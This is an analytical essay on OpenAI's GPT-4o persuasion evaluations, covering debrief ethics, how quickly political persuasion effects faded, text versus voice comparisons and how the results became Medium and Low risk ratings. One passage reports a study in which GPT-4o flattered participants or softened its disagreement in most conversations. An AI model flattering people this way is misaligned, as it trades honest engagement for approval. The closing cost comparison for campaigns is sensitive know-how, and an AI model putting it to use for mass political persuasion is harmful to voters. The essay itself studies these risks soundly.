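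The case for running the study is that OpenAI was about to give this voice to many people, and a controlled test on 3,800 could show beforehand whether it was unusually persuasive. Participants in paid surveys also normally consent to taking part, but they can't easily consent to the persuasion itself, because a warning that a speaker will try to change their minds may put them on guard and distort the measurement. Researchers therefore often explain the purpose afterwards, in a debrief. OpenAI's account of the study mentions neither consent nor review by an ethics board.

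After the follow-up survey, OpenAI gave participants what it calls a "thorough debrief", with audio clips supporting the opposing side, to minimize the persuasive effects. A debrief on the first day would have made it impossible to measure how much of the effect remained after a week, so participants went that week with only one side of the argument.

A clip for the other side can also shift people's views. Clips in the study moved people by 6 to 8 points at first, but less than 2 points of any effect remained by the debrief. An equally persuasive opposing clip could therefore have temporarily pushed participants past their starting point and towards the other party. Its effect was probably weaker, because participants now knew its purpose, and it would also have faded. Simply telling participants that the original message was one-sided would have carried less risk of pushing them towards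 the other party.

The more serious gap is that participants who skipped the follow-up survey presumably never received the debrief, which OpenAI gave to people when they completed that survey. If 15% dropped out, which would not be unusual for an online panel, about 570 people heard one side's case but not the reply. OpenAI doesn't report how many participants returned, or whether it sent the debrief to the rest.

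## What remained after one week

When OpenAI surveyed the voice participants again a week later, about four fifths or more of every effect had gone.

| | Immediately | One week later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% | 14% |
| Human conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% | 20% |
| AI audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% | below zero |
| Human audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% | 15% |

Retention is the effect after one week divided by the immediate effect, so for AI conversations it is 0.82/5.74 ≈ 14%. The human speakers' effects faded nearly as much as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's text gives only the two AI figures and leaves the human ones to the chart, so someone reading only the text could mistake the fading for a weakness of GPT-4o. The human lead in conversations shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0, while the lead in clips hardly changed (1.7 points at first, 1.9 a week later).

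OpenAI reports no follow-up for the text study. It describes measuring persistence as part of its updated method for the voice study, so it probably never surveyed the text participants again. It is unknown whether the effects of GPT-4o's articles and chatbots lasted even a day.

### Why opinions drift back

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people answer most political questions from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than from a finished opinion. Right after someone has argued for a party, those arguments come to mind first. A week later, they compete with everything else the participant knows about the party and has since picked up from news, advertisements and conversation, so their effect can fade even if nobody has refuted them.

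Shifts in party preference should be especially likely to fade because people have many other considerations to fall back on. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested whether a five-minute chat with an AI could warm Democrats towards Republicans. It calls such a chat a light intervention compared with attitudes that people have built over years and that the media presumably reinforce daily.

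Part of the immediate effect may never have been persuasion. Participants who have just heard a plea for one party may give the answers they think the researchers want, or may not want to contradict a person who has been friendly to them. A week later they have less reason to do either, so the effect would appear to decay in the table even though no opinion had changed. Such politeness would inflate the effect of the human conversations most, and they did lose the most in absolute terms, about 7 points. But they also started highest, so ordinary fading would produce the same pattern.

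### The value below zero

Chance is enough to explain the −0.72% for AI clips, though listeners may have turned against the party the clip had favoured. The standard error of each one-week effect is about 0.7 points, on the assumptions used earlier for the precision of the voice study, with 85% of participants returning and an adjustment for their first answers. If the clip's true remaining effect were zero, about one study in six would produce an estimate of −0.72 or lower.

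A shift in the control group could also produce a negative value. Suppose this group moved 1 point towards the favoured party during the week for unrelated reasons, while the people who had heard the AI clip ended 0.28 points above their starting level. The effect would be 0.28 − 1 = −0.72, even if nobody had turned against the party. All four effects would share the same control group, so if its average were half a point too high, every figure in the one-week column would be half a point too low.

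The AI clip's result differed from the human clip's by 1.9 points. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if OpenAI adjusted for earlier answers, but not if it didn't. Even if the gap is real, it could mean only that the AI clip's effect had vanished while a little of the human clip's remained.

### Dropouts, memory and a campaign summer

OpenAI's one-week results cover only the participants who returned for the follow-up survey, and OpenAI doesn't report how many did or whether the share differed between groups. It also doesn't say whether its 3,800 participants are those who began the study or those who finished it. By comparison, in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 924 of 1,104 participants (83.7%) returned after a week, and the share did not differ between the groups.

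As with the immediate effects, dropouts bias the result if different kinds of people leave different arms. For example, 15% of those who heard the AI clip might not return, and they might favour the party by 5 points more than those who do. The average among returning listeners would then be 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points too low. If dropouts in the control group were no different from the rest, this alone would be enough to turn an effect of zero into OpenAI's negative value. Adjusting for participants' first answers would remove much of this bias, but not the part that arises if people the clip persuaded are more or less likely to return.

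If OpenAI calculated the immediate effects from all participants and the one-week effects only from those who returned, it was also comparing different groups of people. The usual remedy is to calculate both effects from the people who answered both times.

Participants may also remember their earlier answers. After only a week, someone who wants to seem consistent can repeat the answer they gave after the conversation, which makes the effect look more durable than it is. They may instead return to the answer they gave before the conversation, if OpenAI asked for one, so the direction of the error is uncertain. This error should matter less after several months.

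OpenAI doesn't date the voice study, but between GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and the publication of the results in August, Joe Biden and Donald Trump debated on television, a gunman wounded Trump, and Biden withdrew from the race. If the study ran in those weeks, these events could also have changed participants' party preferences. Random assignment balances such effects across the arms on average, provided that all arms ran on the same days. The human conversations depended on when speakers were available, so that arm may have run on a different schedule. Even if all arms ran on the same days, events that affected everyone could have erased a small difference that might otherwise have lasted the week.

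### How much could have lasted

The next table applies the same assumptions to the one-week results, with 646 of 760 people returning in each arm. The last column shows half the immediate effect for comparison.

| | One week later | 95% interval, no earlier answer | 95% interval, with earlier answer | Half of the immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 0.8 points | −2.5 to 4.1 | −0.6 to 2.2 | 2.9 |
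| Human conversation | 1.8 points | −1.5 to 5.1 | 0.4 to 3.2 | 4.4 |
| AI clip | −0.7 points | −4.0 to 2.6 | −2.1 to 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Human clip | 1.2 points | −2.1 to 4.5 | −0.2 to 2.6 | 3.9 |

None of the interventions kept its full effect in any column. Where OpenAI could adjust for an earlier answer, none kept even half. Where it could not, the separate estimates for three of the four interventions are too noisy to rule out that half remained, but their average is more informative. It fell from 7.1 points to 0.8, and even without the adjustment its interval reaches only to 3.4, just short of half. These margins are approximate because they ignore the uncertainty in the immediate effects, but it is fairly safe to conclude that most of the effect had gone.

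The persuasive effect may not have faded completely after one week. A lasting effect of 1 or 2 points from an AI conversation fits the data about as well as no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.82 points, OpenAI would have needed about 4,000 returning participants in each arm, more than the whole study had, even after adjusting for earlier answers.

Persuasion that fades quickly can still do harm. A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs the effect to last only a day, and daily conversations could renew the effect before it fades.

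### Independent follow-ups

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in 2024, made durability a central question in this research. They had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and found a lasting reduction in belief over two months of follow-up. But whether a conspiracy took place is a factual question, and good evidence against it is still good a month later. Preferring one party to another is a different kind of opinion, so this result is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have found.

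*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides the comparison with the same model. Its first study ran in Britain from December 2024 to January 2025 and included typed conversations with GPT-4o in two rounds, one on ten policy issues and another on several hundred. The researchers asked participants for their opinions again a month later, and for this analysis they included only those who answered both times.

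In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) followed up with participants after five weeks. They had assigned 5,198 people to a typed conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a three-minute video of a teacher, or a video on an unrelated subject. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should be able to pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The outcome was the average of three five-point questions about benefits for undocumented immigrants. The follow-up was completed by 3,412 people (66%).

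*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest delay before a follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 people rated their opinions on British policy issues again, 5 to 10 months (median 10) after AI systems, laypeople, debaters or canvassers had tried to persuade them.

| Study | Delay | Intervention | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
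|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | GPT-4o conversation, ten issues | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| | | GPT-4o conversation, several hundred issues | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| | | GPT-4o message of 200 words | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | Claude conversation | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
| | | Human video | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% |
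| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | AI conversation | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| | | Human conversation | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The effects are in points on a scale from 0 to 100, except those of Chen and colleagues, which are on a five-point scale. The retention figures are less exact than the table suggests. For the Claude conversations, retention could be anywhere from about 40% to 74% based on the uncertainty in the later effect alone.

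GPT-4o's spoken conversations about parties retained 14% of their initial effect after a week, while its typed conversations about policy retained 36% to 42% after a month. In the third study, the AI systems' effect took most of a year to fall to 14% of its initial size. The remaining 1.9 points were still statistically significant, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, but the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. Participants returned at the same rate after AI and human conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's remaining lead held up when they reweighted the data and tested how far dropouts could have biased it.

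Effects on people's actions were less durable. In a separate experiment, the same researchers had AI and professional canvassers ask people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, they gave participants another chance to donate and detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

One week is a poor basis for a forecast because persuasion apparently doesn't fade at a constant rate. If it did, an effect that fell to 14% of its original size in a week would be at about 0.02% after a month, and one that fell to 40% in a month would be practically zero after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14% after ten months. The studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits a fast early loss followed by a slow one. The 14% that OpenAI found might have lasted for months or kept falling to zero, and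 only a second follow-up could have settled which.

Effects persisted less in experiments on feelings about parties, where the delay or the outcome is closer to OpenAI's. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* found a "faint but consistent" increase in warmth, about 0.15 standard deviations, a week after the five-minute chats. The increase was largest among the most extreme partisans. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), another experiment with AI chats, found no lasting effect on its main outcomes at follow-up.

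One study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), estimated a larger effect after two weeks than immediately. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a chatbot arguing for a position moved people's moral judgments toward it by 0.107 on the study's index immediately and 0.128 two weeks later. The study had only about 50 participants, so the later shift could be anything from almost zero to more than twice the immediate one, and the result isn't good evidence that the effect grew.

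### Why persuasion lasted longer on policy issues

The effects of the voice interventions probably faded faster than those of GPT-4o's typed conversations, which retained 36%. At that rate, an average of 2.6 points would have remained across all four voice interventions, but the interval adjusted for an earlier answer ends at 1.9. This assumes OpenAI had an earlier answer to adjust for. The contrast may be smaller than it looks for GPT-4o's spoken conversations alone, because 36% of their effect would be 2.1 points, which is within their interval even with the adjustment.

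The most likely reason is that OpenAI's study measured party preference instead of views on policy issues. Few people have thought much about college fees for undocumented immigrants, so a new argument can remain a large part of what they know, whereas almost everyone in an American election year has heard more about the two parties than a short conversation could add. Studies of partisan feeling, which found weak or no lasting effects, support this explanation. Chatbots can still shift candidate preferences at the time of the conversation, as Lin and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2025. But some of the immediate shift in OpenAI's study may have come from the politeness or guesswork described above, which would have disappeared within days on any subject. The same could be true of policy conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that effects still present after months are hard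 to explain that way.

Factual content seems a weaker explanation for why the effects lasted. Conversations with more checkable claims clearly persuade more at the time, but there is little evidence that their effects last longer. People might remember a fact longer than a mood, and the AI systems in the 2026 study, which made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, retained at least as large a share of their effect as the human persuaders did. However, the teacher in Chen and colleagues' video told a personal story about students he had known, and his effect lasted as well as the chatbot's.

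The same experiment suggests that length isn't what makes an effect last. The chatbot typed a median of 258 words, fewer than the average single reply (294 words) from the AI systems in the 2026 study, yet more than half of its effect remained after five weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also casts doubt on whether conversation itself makes effects last. The effect of GPT-4o's conversations was initially almost 3 points larger than that of its 200-word message, but a month later the difference was about 0.1 points. OpenAI doesn't say how long its clips and conversations were, but nothing here suggests that longer ones would have kept a larger share of their effect.

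Speech may have a less lasting effect than text because listeners can't go back over an argument. But the teacher's video was also spoken, and it retained 56% of its effect. The video also showed his face and was about a policy, so the comparison doesn't entirely rule out this possibility. A direct test would be to have GPT-4o argue the same case in text and in voice, then survey people again after a week.

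## Whether the results show that voice persuades less than text

OpenAI's experiments don't show that GPT-4o persuades less well when it speaks than when it writes, although OpenAI rated its text Medium for persuasion and its voice Low. Neither experiment compared speech with text. Each compared GPT-4o with people, and OpenAI changed so much between the two that the results could have been the same even if GPT-4o's voice were more persuasive than its writing.

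### The two designs side by side

| | Text study | Voice study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's interventions | Articles and chatbots | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
| Outcome | Opinions on political topics | Hypothetical party preferences |
| Issues | Abortion, the minimum wage, immigration | None named |
| Human baseline | Articles by professional writers | Human audio clips and conversations with a person |
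| Participants | Number not disclosed | More than 3,800, from states with safe Senate races |
| Follow-up | None reported | One week later |
| Date | Not disclosed, probably by early May 2024 | Not disclosed, published 8 August 2024 |

The change of human baseline matters most, because a relative effect depends on the person in the comparison as much as on the AI. The relative effects $R$ in the two media are linked by

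$$\frac{R_{\text{voice}}}{R_{\text{text}}} = \frac{E_{\text{AI, voice}} \,/\, E_{\text{AI, text}}}{E_{\text{human, voice}} \,/\, E_{\text{human, text}}}.$$

GPT-4o's relative effect is its effect divided by a person's in the same medium, so it falls from text to voice if people gain proportionally more than GPT-4o from speaking instead of writing. Suppose that GPT-4o and a professional writer each move readers by 5 points, and that in speech GPT-4o moves listeners by 6 points and a person moves them by 8. GPT-4o's relative effect drops from 100% to 75%, although it is a fifth more persuasive in speech. A low relative effect for voice may therefore mean only that people are very persuasive when they speak.

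OpenAI also used different human baselines, comparing typed chatbots with human articles but spoken AI conversations with human conversations. Comparing GPT-4o's spoken conversations with the human clips instead, as in the text study, would raise their relative effect from 65% to 73% (5.74/7.82). GPT-4o would still trail, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the voice result by itself. But GPT-4o's chatbots might also have looked weaker in the text study if OpenAI had compared them with human chat partners.

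Because the outcome changed between the text and voice studies, comparing effect sizes instead of ratios could be misleading. If party preferences move half as far as views on the minimum wage, GPT-4o's effect will be half as large in the voice study even if its voice is as persuasive as its text. Other differences in outcome could mislead in the same way. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour because research in other fields had found that effects on the two do not always correspond.

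The text study also had more comparisons than the voice study, probably twelve against two. If GPT-4o and the humans were equally persuasive in both media, and each comparison independently had a 5% chance of producing a significant lead for GPT-4o by luck, the probability of at least one such lead would be $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$ in the text study and $1 - 0.95^2 \approx 10\%$ in the voice study.

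The remaining differences between the studies could also matter. The voice study's participants, who lived in states with safe Senate races, may have seen fewer political advertisements that year than the text study's participants. The voice study probably came later, so OpenAI may have used a different version of GPT-4o. Because only the voice study had a follow-up, readers could easily mistake the fading of its effect over time for a weakness of speech.

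### The red teamers' concern about audio

The red teamers considered how speech compares with text, which OpenAI's experiments did not address. Earlier GPT models also produced falsehoods and conspiracy theories in writing, but some testers feared that such claims would do more harm as audio, especially when spoken with emotion.

The red teamers wanted to know whether a false claim is more convincing when people hear it than when they read it. OpenAI cites its persuasion ratings in response, but these don't answer that question. The voice study tests whether GPT-4o's voice is as persuasive as a person's, and OpenAI doesn't report that either study included false claims.

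Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI assumes that speech can affect people more than text. It restricts erotic and violent speech because such speech "may be more evocative or harmful" than the same content in text. It also warns that a human-like voice could lead people to misplace their trust in a model that makes factual errors.

OpenAI already had most of what it needed to compare voice and text directly. To test whether GPT-4o would refuse harmful requests in speech as reliably as in text, it converted written prompts into audio, keeping the requests the same, and scored transcripts of the spoken replies. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 99% of cases in text and 100% in audio. (The typeset version of the system card gives 95% and 93%.) A persuasion test would also have needed human listeners, since a transcript doesn't preserve the tone of voice that worried the red teamers, but OpenAI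 was already recruiting thousands of listeners.

### Why speech might persuade more, or less

A speaker can stress important words, sound sure of a claim or sympathetic to a doubt, and slow down for the difficult parts. A voice also gives listeners the sense that someone is there, which makes an argument harder to dismiss. If people respond to an AI's voice in the same way, the same argument should persuade them more when they hear it than when they read it.

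Research on human messages suggests that this advantage exists but is modest. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose study of expert persuaders used only text, describe political video as slightly more persuasive than text. They also cite work in which high-quality, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. In experiments published in 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to see either political video clips or detailed transcripts of them. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video, but video had a much smaller advantage in changing their opinions. If audio works the same way, the red teamers were right to worry about false claims in particular, even though speech may add little to an ordinary political argument. But video also includes pictures, which are probably what makes an event look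 real.

On the other hand, an AI may lose some of its persuasiveness when it speaks, because speech is slow and leaves time for fewer checkable claims. Conversations with more of these claims tend to be more persuasive. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 452 people talk aloud with GPT-4o for an average of 10.4 minutes. Participant and AI together spoke about 1,310 words in each conversation, or 126 a minute, while most adults read silently at over 200. The researchers also limited GPT-4o's replies to 125 tokens, or roughly 95 words. In Hackenburg and colleagues' text study, the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words. A reply of that length would take about two minutes to say at 150 words a minute, and few people would listen for that long without interrupting.

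Listeners also can't go back to a figure they missed. This probably makes a careful argument with several steps less persuasive, though it could help a weak one, because listeners are less likely to notice gaps in its reasoning.

An artificial or restrained voice could also make the model less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling written messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive, but an artificial voice is a more constant reminder than a label that the speaker is a machine. If OpenAI used one of ChatGPT's preset voices, with an assistant's usual manner, the result may be weak evidence of how persuasive the model would be with a campaigner's voice.

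### Experiments with spoken AI

*The AI's Poker Face* reports the experiment closest to OpenAI's spoken conversations. Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 British adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on an 11-point scale that they centred to run from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). They then randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. In two, participants talked with GPT-4o after it had been instructed to hold one of these positions "if tenable". In the third, they talked with GPT-4o without an assigned position. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views. Everyone then answered the question again.

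| Condition | Participants | Average change | Effect against control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 (−1.29 to −0.64) |
| No assigned position | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 (−0.66 to −0.09) |
| "Too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 (0.14 to 0.62) |
| Control | 164 | −0.22 | |

The effects in the last column apply to someone who starts at the midpoint of the scale, so they don't quite match the simple differences between the average changes. All three conversations shifted opinion by more than chance would explain, even though the researchers never told GPT-4o to persuade anyone.

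The experiment shows that GPT-4o's spoken arguments can change minds, but it had no text arm, so it can't show whether written arguments would have changed more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that typed conversations with GPT-4o moved British adults 2.94 points more than a static message on a scale from 0 to 100. This was a 41% advantage, which implies that the conversations moved them about 10 points in total. On that scale, Frantzi and colleagues' effects are 9.6 points when GPT-4o argued that feminism has not gone far enough and 3.8 points when it argued that feminism has gone too far. Speech therefore looks about as persuasive as text for the first position and less than half as persuasive for the second.

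Since the model and the voice were the same on both sides, this gap must come from the arguments or the audience. GPT-4o introduced evidence in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and addressed the participant's own reasons in 85%. In the "too far" conversations, those figures were 88% and 52%, and it hedged and changed the subject more often. Good arguments that feminism has gone too far may also be scarcer, or British participants may have been less willing to admit that they found them convincing. Changing the side argued was enough to make one effect two and a half times as large as the other, and OpenAI's two studies differed in much more than that.

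The conversations also give weak evidence that a friendly voice adds little to persuasion. GPT-4o flattered participants or softened its disagreement in at least 87% of conversations in each condition. Participants in those conversations felt more positive afterwards and rated the AI as more persuasive than other participants did, but their opinions did not move any further. The evidence is weak because few conversations lacked this warmth, which left little to compare against, and because the researchers judged warmth from transcripts, which leave out how the voice sounded.

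In that experiment, one model transcribed the participant's speech, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and a separate speech model read it aloud with the instruction to sound cheerful and positive. ChatGPT used a similar chain before GPT-4o. The experiment therefore tests GPT-4o's words in another model's synthetic voice, and OpenAI's voice study remains the better evidence on GPT-4o's native speech, despite its gaps.

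Frantzi and colleagues say there is little evidence comparing spoken with written AI persuasion. For text agents, they cite a single consumer study, by Hilde Voorveld and colleagues (2025). According to its title, a voice agent whose stress and rhythm fit the information seemed more human and improved people's attitude to a brand. That supports the case for emphasis, but persuading people about a brand is much easier than persuading them about abortion.

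Other researchers have compared text and voice for purposes other than studying persuasion. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. It measured their emotional well-being. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used the same three-way design to study whether people would turn to an AI or a human for support. Both trials assigned the medium at random, but they don't quite isolate the effect of sound. The two voices in the 2025 trial had different personality instructions, which would change ChatGPT's words as well as its tone. Only 981 of that trial's 2,539 participants completed the month, which would bias a comparison of text and voice if different kinds of people dropped out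 of each group.

*Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) has the opposite strength and weakness. Business students debated strategy cases with an AI that had the same prompts and opposed the students in the same way in both speech and text. But the students chose which medium to use, and the 957 debates split almost evenly between the two. Someone might choose speech when they have a quiet room, plenty of time or a lot to say, and any of these could produce more ideas. Because 92% of the students used both media, a simple divide between talkers and typists can't explain the result, but differences in their circumstances from day to day still could.

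Experiments on political persuasion often change the medium and the source of a message at the same time. In part of their benchmark study, Chen and colleagues compared 30- to 60-second videos of human advocates with typed AI conversations that could last more than eight minutes. This is a fair comparison of two things a campaign might use, but like OpenAI's ratings, it can't isolate the effect of speech versus text, because the speaker, length and format all changed together.

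### How to isolate the medium

With a small change, the setup in *The AI's Poker Face* could compare voice with text directly. GPT-4o already wrote every reply before another model spoke it, so researchers could randomly assign participants to hear the replies or read them. The model, its instructions, the maximum length of a reply, the issue and the opinion question would stay the same. All participants should also answer in the same way, for instance by typing, so that the groups differ only in how they receive the arguments.

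Live conversations would still diverge, since a participant who hears a reply may respond differently from one who reads it. Researchers could avoid this by giving one group an article to read and another group a recording of it. To test the red teamers' concern, they could add a recording of the same words read emotively, and include some false claims, which they would correct afterwards.

Researchers would also have to choose whether to give readers and listeners the same number of words or the same amount of time. Matching the number of words would measure what the sound of a voice adds. People read more arguments than they can hear in the same time, so matching the time would be closer to the choice a campaign faces when it has three minutes of someone's attention.

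Microphone problems and dropped calls could bias the comparison. Frantzi and colleagues lost 29% of the people who had passed their first attention check, probably mostly because of technical problems. If such problems affect only the voice arm, the participants who remain in it will be those with better equipment or more patience. Testing everyone's equipment before random assignment would prevent much of this. A second survey of every arm a week later would show whether the effect of one medium lasts longer than that of the other.

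The difference to look for is probably small. Suppose that text moves people by 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and speech is 20% better or worse, a difference of 1.8 points. Individual changes in the "not far enough" condition had a standard deviation of 18.4 points on that scale. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each arm would need

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 18.4^2}{1.8^2} \approx 1{,}640 \text{ people}.$$

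*The AI's Poker Face* had roughly 150 people per condition, enough to detect only a difference of about 6 points or more. OpenAI's voice study had more than 3,800 participants, enough for two arms of 1,640.

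## How the results became Medium for text and Low for voice

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text Medium for persuasion although it was not more persuasive than human writers' work overall. This is most likely because the Preparedness Framework of December 2023 defined Medium as about as persuasive as ordinary human content. GPT-4o's text apparently came close enough to the professionals' articles to count as equal, while its voice, with 65% and 78% of the human speakers' effect, fell short. This explanation is inferred from OpenAI's definitions, because OpenAI did not publish the numerical thresholds between levels.

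### The four levels

OpenAI (2023) defined the levels mostly by comparing a model's content with human persuasion of increasing strength.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Such articles are very common and have little impact, so an endless supply changes almost nothing |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a one-to-one conversation with a typical, randomly assigned person | A significant aid to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams |
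| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

The scale is based on an economic argument. Strong persuasion is normally scarce because it takes a lot of human effort, as in OpenAI's examples of a one-to-one grassroots conversation and a highly polished podcast. A model could produce any amount of content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. A Medium model would therefore be like "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", even if each piece of its content were no better than what people already produce.

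OpenAI did not explain what a country-wide change agent is. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz took it to mean the people and groups who succeed in persuading others at scale. He found the persuasion levels far too vague and wanted OpenAI to specify how many people a model would have to persuade, of what, and under what conditions. He also suggested a numerical score, on which he would have put the older GPT-4 at about 1.5, between Low and Medium. GPT-4o's text and voice might be only a few tenths apart on such a scale, but with four named levels, a small difference across a threshold looks like a difference in kind.

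OpenAI had acknowledged in advance that its levels and thresholds were "speculative", and said it would give the details of the tests in a scorecard updated for each model. But GPT-4o's published scorecard gives only a level for persuasion and one sentence of explanation.

### Why equalling people was enough for Medium

OpenAI seems to have chosen its human baselines to fit its standard for Medium. The baseline for the text study was articles by professionals, which are close to OpenAI's example of an op-ed from a reputable source. For the spoken conversations, it was a conversation with another human, close to the example of a conversation with a typical person. The human audio clips fit less well. OpenAI's only example of human audio is a polished podcast, which it counts as strong persuasion, and the clips in the study could have been anything from amateur recordings to something of that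 quality.

With baselines like these, a relative effect of 100% puts a model at Medium, and it would have to do considerably better than the human baseline to approach High. OpenAI's later rating of o1, a reasoning model introduced in September 2024, supports this interpretation. OpenAI rated o1 Medium because its arguments were about as persuasive as human-written text on the same topics, and added that o1 did not outperform top human writers or reach the High threshold. The tests had changed by then, so the o1 rating is evidence of what OpenAI meant by Medium but not of the exact cut-off it used for GPT-4o.

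The parity reading also explains why OpenAI could describe the text and voice results in nearly the same words and still rate them differently. In both cases it reported that GPT-4o was "not more persuasive" than people. That is enough to show that a model had not gone well beyond typical human content, but a Medium rating depends on how far below humans the model fell, which OpenAI discloses for voice but not for text.

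Another argument for giving weight to the text study's three wins is that OpenAI defined each level by what a model *can* create. A model that equals a good op-ed on immigration has the capability even if its articles on abortion are poor. On that logic, the best results should count for more than the average. Text would then qualify through its three wins, while voice had none in either format.

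The Low rating for voice is harder to match to the results. Neither study seems to have included a low-quality article, so OpenAI could not have shown that GPT-4o's voice was only as persuasive as one. The rating makes sense only if Low covers everything below Medium, including content much better than a low-quality article.

### Whether 78% is "comparable"

Everything then depends on how close to the human effect a model must come. OpenAI's two ratings rule out some cut-offs and fit others.

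| Possible condition for Medium | GPT-4o's text | GPT-4o's voice | Fits both ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of the human effect in one format | Unknown | Met, by clips | No |
| At least 80% of the human effect in one format | Unknown | Not met | Yes, if the text reached 80% |
| A larger effect than the human baseline in at least one comparison | Met | Not met | Yes |
| No statistically significant shortfall | Unknown | Depends on the precision of the study | Only if the voice study was precise enough |

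If OpenAI required the same minimum relative effect for a Medium rating in both media, and reaching it in one format was enough, the minimum was above 78%. (If OpenAI pooled the clips and conversations, the voice's relative effect was 71%, and the minimum was above that.) GPT-4o's text must then have had more than 78% of the professionals' effect, but probably no more than about 100%, since it was "not more persuasive" overall. That range would be more information about the text results than OpenAI gives anywhere else. But it assumes a common cut-off, and OpenAI may have set one for each study. A cut-off in points of opinion, for instance, could hardly have been the same for views on abortion and party preferences.

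The last two conditions in the table have odd consequences. If one win is enough, the text study's larger number of comparisons made Medium easier to reach. If a model counts as comparable whenever researchers can't establish a shortfall, a small, noisy study leads to a higher rating. That might be defensible as caution, since a developer who wanted a lower rating would have to pay for a larger experiment. Under the assumptions used earlier for the voice study, the clips would have met this condition unless OpenAI could adjust for participants' earlier answers.

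Another approach is to ask which yardstick a result is nearer to. Let a low-quality article have $x$ percent of the effect of typical human content. The halfway point between the Low and Medium yardsticks is

$$\frac{x + 100}{2},$$

so 78% is nearer to Low only if $x$ is above 56, and 65% is nearer to Low only if $x$ is above 30. Nobody has measured $x$ for these studies. It could well be high, because the experiment with 24 language models described earlier found that the largest ones wrote only slightly more persuasive messages than much smaller ones. If a mediocre article has 70% of a good one's effect, then GPT-4o's conversations were below the Low yardstick and its clips were just above it, which would justify the rating. But the whole distance from Low to Medium would then be 30% of an effect of several points, and a study would need thousands of people in each arm to place a model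 reliably within it.

The quality of the human speakers matters just as much. OpenAI's standard is a *typical* person, so if the speakers it hired were unusually persuasive, the relative effects understate how GPT-4o compares with that standard. GPT-4o's clips would be about as persuasive as a typical speaker's if the speakers in the study were 28% more persuasive than typical, since 0.78 × 1.28 ≈ 1. For conversations, the speakers would have to be 54% more persuasive. It is easy to imagine a practised speaker being 28% more persuasive than typical, but 54% would take an exceptional one, so the Low rating is more likely to be right for conversations than for clips.

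OpenAI also intended to test what it called the "worst known case", a version of the model fine-tuned for the misuse being tested, with tailored prompts and no safeguards. If participants heard an ordinary assistant's voice, the experiment would fall short of this.

The economic rationale is the strongest reason to doubt that 65% belongs in Low. Suppose that a campaign has a budget $B$, that reaching one person costs $c$, and that each person moves by an average of $E$ points. The campaign's total effect is $BE/c$, and the AI's total relative to the human speakers' is

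$$\frac{B E_{\text{AI}} / c_{\text{AI}}}{B E_{\text{human}} / c_{\text{human}}} = R \times \frac{c_{\text{human}}}{c_{\text{AI}}}.$$

GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones, so they would be more cost-effective if they were more than 35% cheaper. For example, if a conversation cost $10 with a paid canvasser and 50 cents with GPT-4o (both invented prices), GPT-4o would achieve 0.65 × 20 = 13 times as much for the same money. The advantage is much smaller for clips, because a campaign can record a human once and play the recording to a million people. An AI's lower cost therefore matters more for conversations, even though its effect relative to humans is lower there than for clips.

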